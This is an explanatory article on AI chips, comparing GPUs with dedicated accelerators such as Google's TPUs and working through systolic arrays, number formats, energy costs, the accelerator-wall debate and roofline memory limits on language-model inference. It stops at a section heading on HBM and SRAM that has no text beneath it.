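# GPUs, dedicated AI accelerators and how long new AI hardware takes to arrive

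## What AI chips compute, and the kinds of chip that do it

An AI chip is a processor that trains or runs neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first built to draw images but which can run almost any program with enough parallel work. Most of the others are dedicated accelerators, designed mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the longest-running example. GPUs still earn roughly 80% of AI chip revenue, according to Patel and Singh's survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But Google and Amazon now run their own accelerators in very large numbers, and OpenAI unveiled its first in June 2026.

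### Matrix multiplication

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer holds a table of numbers called weights, and its main job is to multiply the incoming numbers by the weights and add up the results. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, so four weights. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the layer computes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 4 & -2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\cdot 1+1\cdot 4 & \; 2\cdot 3+1\cdot(-2)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

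That is four multiplications and two additions. Now add a second pair of inputs, 0 and 5, as another row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 4 & -2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6 & 4\\ 20 & -10\end{pmatrix}$$

The arithmetic has doubled, but the chip still needs to fetch the four weights only once. This saving greatly affects how fast a chip can run a model. The layer then applies a simple function to each result. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, so −10 becomes 0. The layer then passes the new numbers to the next layer.

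The matrices in real layers have thousands of rows and columns. With the ordinary method, multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix takes $m \cdot k \cdot n$ multiplications. No entry of the answer depends on any other entry, so a chip can compute as many at once as it has circuits for. The order of the steps doesn't depend on the data, so software can plan the whole calculation in advance.

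Today's language models use a network design called the Transformer, which adds an operation called attention. Attention compares the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) with one another. For $n$ tokens it produces an $n \times n$ table of scores, which is again the product of two matrices. The table has a million scores for a text of 1,000 tokens and ten billion for one of 100,000.

### Training and inference

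Training finds a network's weights. The network processes an example, and the training program measures the error, works backward through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference runs the finished network without changing its weights. The textbook chapter *AI Acceleration* explains that training usually needs more precise numbers than inference because the adjustments are small and errors in them can prevent training from converging.

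Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass of training takes about four more, which gives the usual rule of six operations per weight per token for training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train by Patel and Singh's figures. Running it takes about 350 billion operations per token, so inference would use as much arithmetic as training did after roughly 900 billion tokens. A service with 100 million users who each exchange 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in nine days. A firm with that many users has an obvious reason to want a chip that only does inference.

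### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

Prefill and decode put very different demands on a chip. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. To decode one token for one user, the chip must read all 140 gigabytes and do about 140 billion operations, or one per byte. To prefill a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it can read the weights once and do a thousand times as much arithmetic, or about 1,000 operations per byte. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do about 300 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. So prefill keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while decode for a single user leaves nearly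 all of them waiting for data from memory.

Operators avoid part of this by processing many requests together. A batch size of 64 lets one reading of the weights serve 64 users, just as the second row of the small example above reused the same four weights. Batching doesn't reduce reads of the key-value cache, because each user has a separate one. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for a single text of 128,000 tokens takes up 43 gigabytes in Meta's 70-billion-weight LLaMA 3, and the chip has to reread that cache for each token it produces.

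Some firms now give the two phases to different chips. Amazon's Trainium3SR, which Dotson (2026) describes in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, uses the company's Trainium3 accelerator for prefill and a new chip with fast on-chip memory for decode. Amazon's own language model, Ergo, produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. (These are Amazon's figures, and the second one is a peak.)

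### How the two kinds of chip are organised

A GPU has many programmable cores that share a large memory. The programmer splits a task into thousands of small threads, and the hardware runs them in groups, with every thread in a group carrying out the same instruction on different data. When one group is waiting for data from memory, the core switches to another. Caches, small memories close to the cores, automatically keep copies of recently used data in case a thread needs them again. This design is not specific to neural networks, but it suits them because matrix multiplication splits easily into parallel pieces. Researchers were training networks on consumer graphics cards by 2012.

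Nvidia later added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its GPUs. These circuits multiply small blocks of a matrix in one go. The H100 has 528 of them, four in each of its 132 clusters of cores.

Google's TPU has a few big units where the GPU has hundreds of small ones. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, describe a chip with just two large cores, a layout that every training TPU has kept since 2017. They chose two as a compromise. One giant core would need long, slow wires, while lots of tiny cores would leave software with the job of tying them together. The newest of these chips, Ironwood, has four matrix units, each a grid of 256 by 256 multiplying cells in a layout known as a systolic array. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Google's "TensorCore" is one of the two whole cores, and Nvidia's "tensor core"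 is only a matrix unit.)

The TPU also handles memory differently. The compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, decides in advance when each block of data moves from main memory to the core, and the program waits for a signal that the block has arrived. The chip has no caches to predict which data the program will need next. This saves circuitry and makes timing predictable, but it requires a good compiler. The TPU is still programmable. In addition to its matrix units, it has vector units for the other steps of a network and separate small cores that look up scattered entries in large tables. These small cores take up about 5% of the chip's area.

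TPUs typically have a few large cores, but some other dedicated accelerators have many more. OpenAI's Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Cerebras, an American company, makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 900,000 small cores. Like the TPU, these chips were designed for neural networks and leave out much of what other programs would need.

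### From general to dedicated

These chips are better described as a range than as two separate categories. Patel and Singh describe the range as a trade-off between programmability and efficiency. At the general end, the central processing unit (CPU) has a modest number of sophisticated cores and copes well with programs that involve many decisions and unpredictable behaviour. An early GPU gives up some of that ability for far more parallel arithmetic. A GPU with matrix units, like the H100, is more specialised, since a good part of its silicon is useful only to programs that multiply matrices. The TPU is designed around matrix multiplication but can still both train and run many types of network.

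Other chips only do inference. *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip* (OpenAI, 2026) presents one of these, Jalapeño, as a design for language models in general, including other companies' models. The Groq chip is narrower in practice because it mainly handles decode. Start-ups such as Etched are designing chips specifically for Transformers. The most specialized design is a chip with one model's weights fixed in its circuits. It would never have to fetch a weight from memory, but its owner would need a new chip for every new model.

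Designs also move along this range over time. In 1980 Intel sold a separate chip, the 8087, to speed up arithmetic on numbers with fractions, and by 1989 it had built the same function into its ordinary processors. *AI Acceleration* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which general chips absorb the specialised circuits that prove useful. Matrix units in GPUs fit this pattern well, so a comparison between "GPUs" and "accelerators" depends heavily on which GPU is being compared.

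Nvidia now sells both GPUs and dedicated accelerators. In December 2025 it licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up, in a deal worth about $20 billion, and in March 2026 it announced the Groq 3 accelerator. According to 财联社's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia's Dion Harris said that the aim was to match processors to different parts of the work, not to replace GPUs. The report adds that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, plans to give Groq chips about a quarter of the data-centre space meant for coding applications and Nvidia's Rubin GPUs the rest.

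### The main chips

Merchant chips are for sale to any buyer, while custom chips are designed by or for a large user for its own needs. Other companies can still use some custom chips. Anthropic, for example, trains and serves its Claude models on a cluster of roughly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. OpenAI's Jalapeño is for internal use for now, though Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company has not ruled out a wider release.

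| Chip | Maker | Kind | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | GPU with matrix units; merchant | 2022 |
| Blackwell | Nvidia | GPU with matrix units; merchant | 2024 (announced) |
| Rubin | Nvidia | GPU with matrix units; merchant | 2026 (shipping) |
| TPU v2, v3, v4, v5p, Ironwood | Google | Dedicated accelerator, training and inference; custom | 2017, 2018, 2021, 2023, 2025 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | Dedicated accelerator, training and inference; custom | 2025 (first shipped) |
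| Groq 3 | Nvidia | Dedicated accelerator, inference only; merchant | 2026 (announced) |
| CS-3 | Cerebras | Dedicated accelerator, training and inference; merchant | 2024 (announced) |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI, with Broadcom | Dedicated accelerator, inference only; custom | 2026 (unveiled) |

Several of these chips are very new. NVIDIA confirmed in its results of November 17, 2026 that Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines Rubin GPUs with the company's Vera CPUs, had shipped. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Groq 3 reached full production in August, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*. Trainium3SR has been in limited preview since December 1, and Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in 2027. Google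 has announced an eighth generation of TPU, which Patel and Singh say is reportedly split into one chip for training and another for inference.

### The forecasting question

If a firm decides today to build a different kind of chip, how long will it take for that chip to make AI models cheaper, faster or more capable?

Estimates of how long Jalapeño took to develop depend on the start and end points chosen. OpenAI gives nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months to tape-out, because it counts from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. Neither figure includes making or installing the chips. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, about two and a half years after hiring began. That is within the two to three years that Jouppi and colleagues give as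 the normal time to design, fabricate and deploy an accelerator. The first deployment may also be small, in which case most of the effect on AI would come only with the ramp, the period in which production climbs to full volume.

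## How specialised arithmetic saves energy and silicon

When a processor multiplies two numbers, it usually uses most of the energy to fetch and decode the instruction, read the numbers from registers (small storage slots next to the arithmetic circuits) and store the result. Designers of dedicated accelerators save energy mainly by making the chip do these steps less often. They also use shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits. GPU designers have since adopted both methods, so a dedicated chip's advantage in arithmetic alone is much smaller than it was in 2015.

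### Energy per operation

The figures that engineers usually quote come from Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, who published them in 2014 for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process. That process was already several years old at the time, and Amazon's Trainium3 now uses a 3-nanometre one. The absolute values are therefore history, but the ratios are still useful. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, sets them beside the silicon area of each circuit. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with some digits for the value and some for the power.)

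| Operation, 45-nanometre process | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | n/a |
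| Reading 32 bits from DRAM, the main memory outside the chip | 640 | n/a |

The basic step of a matrix multiplication is a multiply-add. In 16-bit floating point, the multiplication uses 1.1 picojoules and the addition 0.4. Dally puts the energy for fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its operands at 30 picojoules, so arithmetic accounts for about 5% of the 31.5-picojoule total. If the 16-bit weight has to come from DRAM, the chip uses another 320 picojoules, and the share of arithmetic drops below 0.5%.

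A sophisticated CPU uses far more energy per instruction than the arithmetic itself needs. Dally's example is an ARM processor on a 28-nanometre process, which uses about 250 picojoules per instruction, whereas a 16-bit integer addition needs 0.03 picojoules.

A designer can spread the 30 picojoules over many multiply-adds by starting them all with one instruction. The memory energy per multiply-add also falls if the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. When one weight from DRAM serves 128 multiply-adds, the DRAM energy for each falls from 320 picojoules to 2.5. Matrix multiplication allows both savings because the order of its steps is known in advance. The memory problem remains on newer manufacturing processes, where Patel and Singh put the energy of a DRAM access at roughly a thousand times that of an arithmetic operation.

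### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

Systolic arrays achieve both savings. In Google's version, each cell of the grid holds one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right per cycle. Each cell multiplies its current input by its weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above and passes the result to the cell below.

The small example from the previous section fits on an array of four cells. The weights are 1 and 3 in the top row and 4 and −2 in the bottom row. The two pairs of inputs are (2, 1) and (0, 5). The first number of each pair goes into the top row, and the second goes into the bottom row one cycle later, so that it meets the partial sum coming down from the top row.

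| Cycle | Top left (1) | Top right (3) | Bottom left (4) | Bottom right (−2) | Results leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | idle | idle | idle | none |
| 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 + 1 × 4 = 6 | idle | 6 |
| 3 | idle | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 + 5 × 4 = 20 | 6 + 1 × (−2) = 4 | 20 and 4 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 0 + 5 × (−2) = −10 | −10 |

The array produced the same four numbers as before. It read each input from memory once, used it twice, and wrote no partial sums back to memory. The first TPU used this design to save energy, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017).

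The cells in this example are idle half the time, because the last cells have to wait for work to reach them and the first cells finish early. In general, $m$ rows of input need $m + 2n - 2$ cycles to pass through an array of $n$ by $n$ cells. With 128 rows and a 128-wide array, that is 382 cycles, and each cell works for only a third of them. With 4,096 rows, the share rises to 94%. Google's chips also avoid most of this loss by sending in each block immediately after the previous one. The new weights are already stored in the cells, and each cell switches to them when the front of the new block reaches it.

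The TPU v2 of 2017 has two arrays of 128 by 128 cells. Each array performs 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle, or 32,768 operations counting multiplication and addition separately. Only 128 new inputs cross an array's left edge in each cycle, so each input takes part in 128 multiply-adds. The chip's peak of 46 trillion operations per second across both arrays implies a clock rate of about 700 million cycles per second.

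Specialisation also saves a lot of silicon. A processor that runs unpredictable programs needs extensive circuitry to select its next operation. In the first TPU, control took up 2% of the chip, compared with 30% for arithmetic and 37% for the memories that hold data in transit.

### The cost of a large array

An array runs at full speed only if the matrix fits it. If one dimension of a layer is 300, an array 256 cells wide needs two passes. Two passes have room for 512 numbers, so the layer fills 59% of the space. An array 128 cells wide needs three passes, which have room for 384, so the layer fills 78%. If both dimensions are 300, those shares drop to 34% and 61%.

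Google's engineers modelled a larger version of the first TPU and found that a wider array of multipliers could be slower. One of their language networks used 600-by-600 matrices. The existing 256-wide array needed nine steps and 18 microseconds to process one. A 512-wide array would have needed only four steps, but each would have taken four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

Real networks also left cells empty on the array that Google did build. One image-recognition network ran at only 14 trillion operations per second on a chip capable of 92 trillion. Some of its layers were so narrow that about half the cells held no useful weight even when the array was running, and the array spent another 35% of the time waiting for weights.

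Google chose arrays of 128 by 128 multipliers for TPU v2. Norrie and Patil (2020), two of its engineers, compared ways to arrange the same number of multipliers. Four arrays of 128 by 128 achieved 1.6 times the utilisation of a single 256 by 256 array. Sixteen arrays of 64 by 64 raised this only to 1.7 times, and they would have used each number half as many times. The smaller arrays would also have needed more wiring, according to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (2020), which covered the same presentation.

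Ironwood has gone back to 256-wide arrays. Large Transformers have layers thousands of numbers wide, and the width is often a multiple of 256, so few of the array's cells are left empty. A start-up that designs a chip for Transformers is similarly betting that future layer sizes will suit its hardware.

### Shorter numbers

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some fraction bits. The exponent determines how large or small the number can be, and the fraction determines how finely the format can distinguish neighbouring values. For decades the usual choice for neural networks was FP32, which has 32 bits. The shorter formats divide up their bits in different ways:

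| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Range at full precision | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$ | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00006 to 65,504 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$ | 0.4% |
| FP8, wide-range version | 5 | 2 | 0.00006 to 57,344 | 11% |
| FP8, precise version | 4 | 3 | 0.016 to 448 | 6% |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 6 | 20% |

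FP16 and BF16 both have 16 bits, but BF16 is less precise so that it can cover the full range of FP32. According to Jouppi and colleagues, TPU v2 was the first neural-network accelerator to depart from the standard formats in this way, because Google had found that range mattered more than precision. During training, for example, the correction to a weight might be a billionth. FP16 rounds a number that small to zero, so the network learns nothing from it. BF16 stores it with an error of at most 0.4%. Errors of that size go in both directions, so they partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products.

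BF16 was also a safe choice. It consists of the first 16 bits of an FP32 number. Jouppi, who led the design of the first TPU, said in a talk that Google's software already stored FP32 values in that form, so Google had some evidence that its networks could tolerate the lost precision.

Shortening the fraction saves a lot of silicon because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, as does the work in long multiplication on paper. Counting the leading 1 that the format leaves out, FP32 has 24 binary digits, FP16 has 11 and BF16 has 8. The squares are 576, 121 and 64, so a BF16 multiplier should need about half the silicon of an FP16 one and a ninth of that of an FP32 one. In Dally's table, the FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times the size of the FP16 one, close to the 4.8 expected from the squares.

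Precision still matters for sums. BF16 has 8 significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a chip added up a long list of ones in BF16, the total would reach 256 and stay there. TPU v2 therefore multiplies in BF16 but adds up the products in FP32, which is practical because additions use little energy and silicon.

FP8 halves the number of bits again, and FP4 halves it once more. FP4 can represent only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Software has to multiply a group of numbers by a common scale factor to bring them into this range, and how well this works depends heavily on the size of the group. Patel and Singh report that language models with more than about 7 billion weights produce outliers around a hundred times larger than typical values. If the scale has to fit an outlier of 100 into a format whose largest value is 6, a typical value of 1 becomes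 0.06 and rounds to zero. The Next Platform reported Dally's warning that accuracy drops steeply when a designer simply moves from FP8 to FP4.

His team's solution is to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so an outlier reduces precision only within its group. On a small test chip, the extra circuitry used 0.8% of the energy. The chip did 96 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, roughly ten times the efficiency of the H100, with almost no loss of accuracy on BERT, an older language model. But it ran at a very low voltage with half its inputs set to zero, so a whole product is unlikely to do as well.

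### Matrix units come to the GPU

Nvidia added its first tensor cores in 2017, in the V100. In Horowitz's terms, a tensor-core instruction for 16-bit numbers uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, about as much as the arithmetic in 73 separate multiply-adds. The overhead is still 30 picojoules, but it is spread across all 73, so the energy per multiply-add falls sixteenfold, from 31.5 picojoules to about 1.9.

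Overhead accounts for 95% of the energy used by the plain instruction and 21% of that used by the tensor-core instruction, or 16% with 8-bit integers. (Dally's slide gives 2000% instead of 95%, apparently because it divides the plain instruction's overhead by the energy of the arithmetic alone, but divides the tensor-core overhead by the total.) A dedicated chip that removed all the remaining overhead would therefore save about a fifth of the energy of a 16-bit matrix multiplication. Compared with a GPU without tensor cores, it could have saved nearly all of the energy.

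Tensor cores account for only part of the progress in Nvidia's GPUs. Dally compares the K20X of 2012, with a peak of 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which has a peak of 4,000 trillion. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own write-up of the talk, presents this as a thousandfold improvement in ten years. Dally splits it into four factors:

$$16 \times 12.5 \times 2.5 \times 2 = 1{,}000$$

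Smaller number formats, from FP32 down to 8 bits, account for a factor of 16. Complex instructions, including those that run the tensor cores, account for a factor of 12.5. Better manufacturing, from 28 nanometres to 5, contributes only 2.5. Sparsity contributes the last factor of 2, because the hardware can skip the zeros when two out of every four weights are zero.

The K20X peak rate is for 32-bit operations, while the H100 rate is for 8-bit ones. The factor for sparsity applies only to networks pruned to fit the pattern, so the gain for ordinary dense matrices is about 500-fold. The Next Platform also gives a different split, with a factor of 4 for precision and 100 for architecture. The splits probably differ in how they count the gain from lower precision. Numbers with a quarter of the bits take up a quarter of the memory, but by the square rule their multipliers can be about sixteen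 times smaller.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI hardware, finds a similar pattern in a larger set of GPUs. Raw operations per second have grown by about 20% a year, which compounds to only about sixfold in a decade. Tensor cores and shorter formats have added further gains.

### The first TPU's thirtyfold lead

Google's first TPU, an inference-only chip that went into service in 2015, shows how large the gap between dedicated accelerators and GPUs once was. It had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit integers, 25 times as many as the Nvidia K80 GPU Google was then using, and drew less than half the power. "In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports 25 to 29 times the K80's performance per watt, which is the source of the "30 times" that people still quote.

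Those figures exclude the power used by the host server that each accelerator needs. With the host included, the advantage was 14 to 16 times. Google justified the project with the higher figures, but the lower range is arguably fairer for an operator, who pays for the whole machine's electricity.

Individual results varied widely around the average. On six of Google's own networks, the TPU ranged from no faster than the K80 to 60 times as fast. Part of the lead came from Google's response-time limits. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to batches of 16 and 37% of its maximum speed. The TPU could handle batches of 200 within the same limit and reached 80% of its own maximum.

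The paper compared 8-bit arithmetic on the TPU with floating-point arithmetic on the K80, which had no fast 8-bit mode. Nvidia added one in the P40, which came out in 2016 and had a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. The TPU's peak performance per watt of TDP was 66 times the K80's but only 6.5 times the P40's. Jouppi and colleagues object that the P40 wasn't available in early 2015 and used a newer process, and that no one knew how much of its peak it could deliver under Google's time limits. All of that is true, but a large part of the TPU's lead over the K80 clearly came from the number format, and Nvidia needed only about a year and a half to copy it.

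The headline figure does not reflect the TPU's poor efficiency at low load. At 10% of full load, it still used 88% of its full power, compared with 66% for the K80. The designers had been in a hurry and left out many energy-saving features.

### What five generations added

Google's training TPUs have improved a great deal since then. The 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues gives the peak figures for each generation:

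| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v3 (2018) | TPU v4 (2021) | TPU v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 operations per second (trillions) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | n/a | n/a | n/a | 459 | 4,614 |
| Peak performance per watt of TDP, relative to TPU v2 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 29.3 |

The 29-fold gain in the last row compares FP8 operations on Ironwood with BF16 operations on TPU v2. Ironwood does twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16, so the gain is 14.7-fold when both chips are measured in BF16. That is still an improvement of about 40% a year over eight years.

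Performance per watt did not improve at a steady rate, however. TPU v5p was only 6% better than TPU v4, while Ironwood was 5.6 times better than TPU v5p, or 2.8 times in BF16. Extrapolating from any one pair of generations would have given a badly wrong forecast for the next.

Peak figures also overstate what operators get. Google Cloud's measurements from January 2026 show that Ironwood chips deliver five times as many useful operations as TPU v5p chips. Peak performance rose tenfold in 8-bit arithmetic and fivefold in BF16. Carbon emissions per operation fell by a factor of 3.7. Most of those emissions come from electricity, so this implies that real performance per watt also improved by a factor of about 3.7, which is two thirds of the gain in peak performance per watt.

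### The accelerator wall

Specialisation may not go on delivering gains like these. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argued in *The Accelerator Wall* that after the first few generations of a specialised chip, most of the improvement comes from better transistors. There are only so many ways to lay out a given calculation on a given amount of silicon, and a designer can exploit each one only once.

To test this, they collected the datasheets of about 2,600 CPUs and GPUs and modelled how fast a chip ought to be, given its manufacturing process, size, clock rate and power. They then divided the gain that each specialised chip had actually achieved by the gain that the model predicted:

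$$\text{specialisation return} = \frac{\text{actual gain}}{\text{gain from better transistors}}$$

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case, because the calculation never changes. Between 2012 and 2016, the performance of dedicated mining chips per unit of area rose 510-fold. Better transistors explained a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for better design. The earlier move from CPUs to dedicated chips had brought an enormous gain, but miners could make that move only once. Over several generations, GPUs became 13 to 16 times faster at drawing games, and better design contributed a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. Among chips that decode video, the fastest designs made worse use of their transistors than the oldest one did.

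Neural networks were the exception. On FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire, the specialisation return for image recognition had risen up to sixfold within a few years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the return to level off. In an article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, they describe the paradox that an application important enough to attract good accelerators will soon have designs that are hard to improve.

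Google replied in the 2026 paper, where Jouppi and colleagues write that TPUs have "hurdled" the wall because the peak performance of a complete TPU supercomputer grew 3,600-fold in eight years. This isn't a very good answer to the argument. A factor of 36 comes from connecting more chips, and a factor of 2 comes from FP8. The remaining factor of 50 is the BF16 gain per chip, and Jouppi and colleagues don't work out how much of it is due to better transistors. They do write that TPUs evolved mainly by adding more and larger components, as denser manufacturing allowed, rather than new features, which is close to what Fuchs and Wentzlaff would have predicted.

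Dally's breakdown, which attributes only a factor of 2.5 out of 1,000 to manufacturing, also depends on what counts as a manufacturing gain, so it is weaker evidence against Fuchs and Wentzlaff than it appears. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count all the extra transistors as a gain from manufacturing, whereas Dally's figures include much of their effect under complex instructions, because the tensor cores that execute those instructions take up space on the chip.

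The 2019 forecasts themselves have proved less accurate. They assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last manufacturing process, but 3-nanometre chips are already on the market. The limit to shrinking transistors, if there is one, is therefore further off than forecast.

Shorter number formats provide the biggest gain that clearly doesn't depend on manufacturing, but that gain is limited. Going from FP32 to FP4 halved the number of bits three times, and two more halvings would leave a single bit per number.

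## Memory and links between chips

Shorter numbers also reduce the amount of data a chip has to move. During decoding, this often matters more than the simpler arithmetic, because a chip serving one user spends most of its time loading weights from memory. Memory speed therefore sets a limit that better multipliers can't raise. When a model is too big for one chip, the time chips take to exchange results also limits speed.

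### The roofline model

Engineers usually estimate the memory limit with the roofline model:

$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

$P$ is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, $B$ is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second), and $I$ is the number of operations the program does for each byte it reads. On a graph, the attainable rate rises in a straight line as $I$ increases, until it reaches a corner at $I = P/B$ and stays flat at $P$. Memory bandwidth limits the program's speed below that corner, and the peak arithmetic rate limits it above.

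Take a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, and ignore the key-value cache for now. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, a comparison of eight hardware platforms, list the H100 at 3.35 terabytes per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its corner is therefore at 591 operations per byte. Decoding for a single user takes 2 operations per weight, and so 2 per byte:

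$$\min(1{,}979,\; 3.35 \times 2) = 6.7 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory. If it has to read all 70 gigabytes of the model's weights for each token, it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the chip performs about 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

With a batch size of 64, each weight serves 64 users, and the program does 128 operations per byte. Total output rises to about 3,060 tokens per second, and each user still gets 48. Total output can keep rising without slowing each user until the batch size reaches about 295, where the program does 591 operations per byte and the chip produces 14,100 tokens per second. Adding users beyond that point slows everyone down.

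The same calculation works for Ironwood and for Nvidia's Rubin, using NVIDIA's current specifications:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Most tokens per second at batch size 1 | Batch size at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (GPU) | 3.35 | 1,979 | 48 | 295 |
| Ironwood (dedicated) | 7.3 | 4,614 | 104 | 316 |
| Rubin (GPU) | 19.2 | 17,500 | 274 | 456 |

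The H100 and Ironwood need almost the same batch size to keep their arithmetic circuits busy, even though the H100 is a GPU and Ironwood is a dedicated accelerator. Rubin is the fastest of the three for a single user, but it needs the largest batch to keep its circuits busy.

The number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read a byte from memory has been rising for years, because designers have found it easier to add multipliers than bandwidth. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. The ratio has also risen in Google's TPUs, from 66 BF16 operations per byte in TPU v2 to 316 in Ironwood.

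### What the key-value cache changes

The corner batch sizes in the table are too optimistic, because every user also has a key-value cache. In LLaMA 3 70B, each of 80 layers stores 8 sets of keys and values with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes per number, one token of text takes up:

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

The cache for a text of 4,096 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights leave 10 of them free, which is enough for seven users with texts of that length. A batch of 295 such users would need almost 400 gigabytes for the caches alone. Ironwood has 206 gigabytes and could hold the weights and the caches of about 100 users.

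More capacity would help only up to a point, because rereading the caches takes up bandwidth too. For a batch size of $b$, weights of $W$ bytes and a cache of $K$ bytes per user, memory limits the total output to

$$\frac{b \times B}{W + b \times K} \text{ tokens per second.}$$

As $b$ grows, this approaches $B/K$. With texts of 4,096 tokens, that ceiling is about 5,400 tokens per second on Ironwood, whose arithmetic could support 33,000. On both Ironwood and the H100, arithmetic can become the limit only if texts are shorter than about 700 tokens. Many texts are far longer, and NVIDIA writes that an AI agent's context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens over a session.

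A 128,000-token text needs a 43-gigabyte cache, which lowers Ironwood's limit for a single user from 104 tokens per second to 65. The chip can hold only three such caches, and with three users at once, each would get at most 37 tokens per second.

Whatever the batch size, each number in LLaMA 3's cache is used in only about 16 operations, or 8 per byte, while the H100 could do 591 per byte. Model designers have eased the problem by shrinking the cache. GPT-3 keeps separate keys and values for each of its attention heads (the units that compare tokens in parallel), and by Patel and Singh's figures it would need 618 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. In LLaMA 3 70B, eight heads share each set of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own. This eightfold reduction is nearly as large a gain as the tenfold increase in TPU memory bandwidth over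 eight years.

### HBM and SRAM

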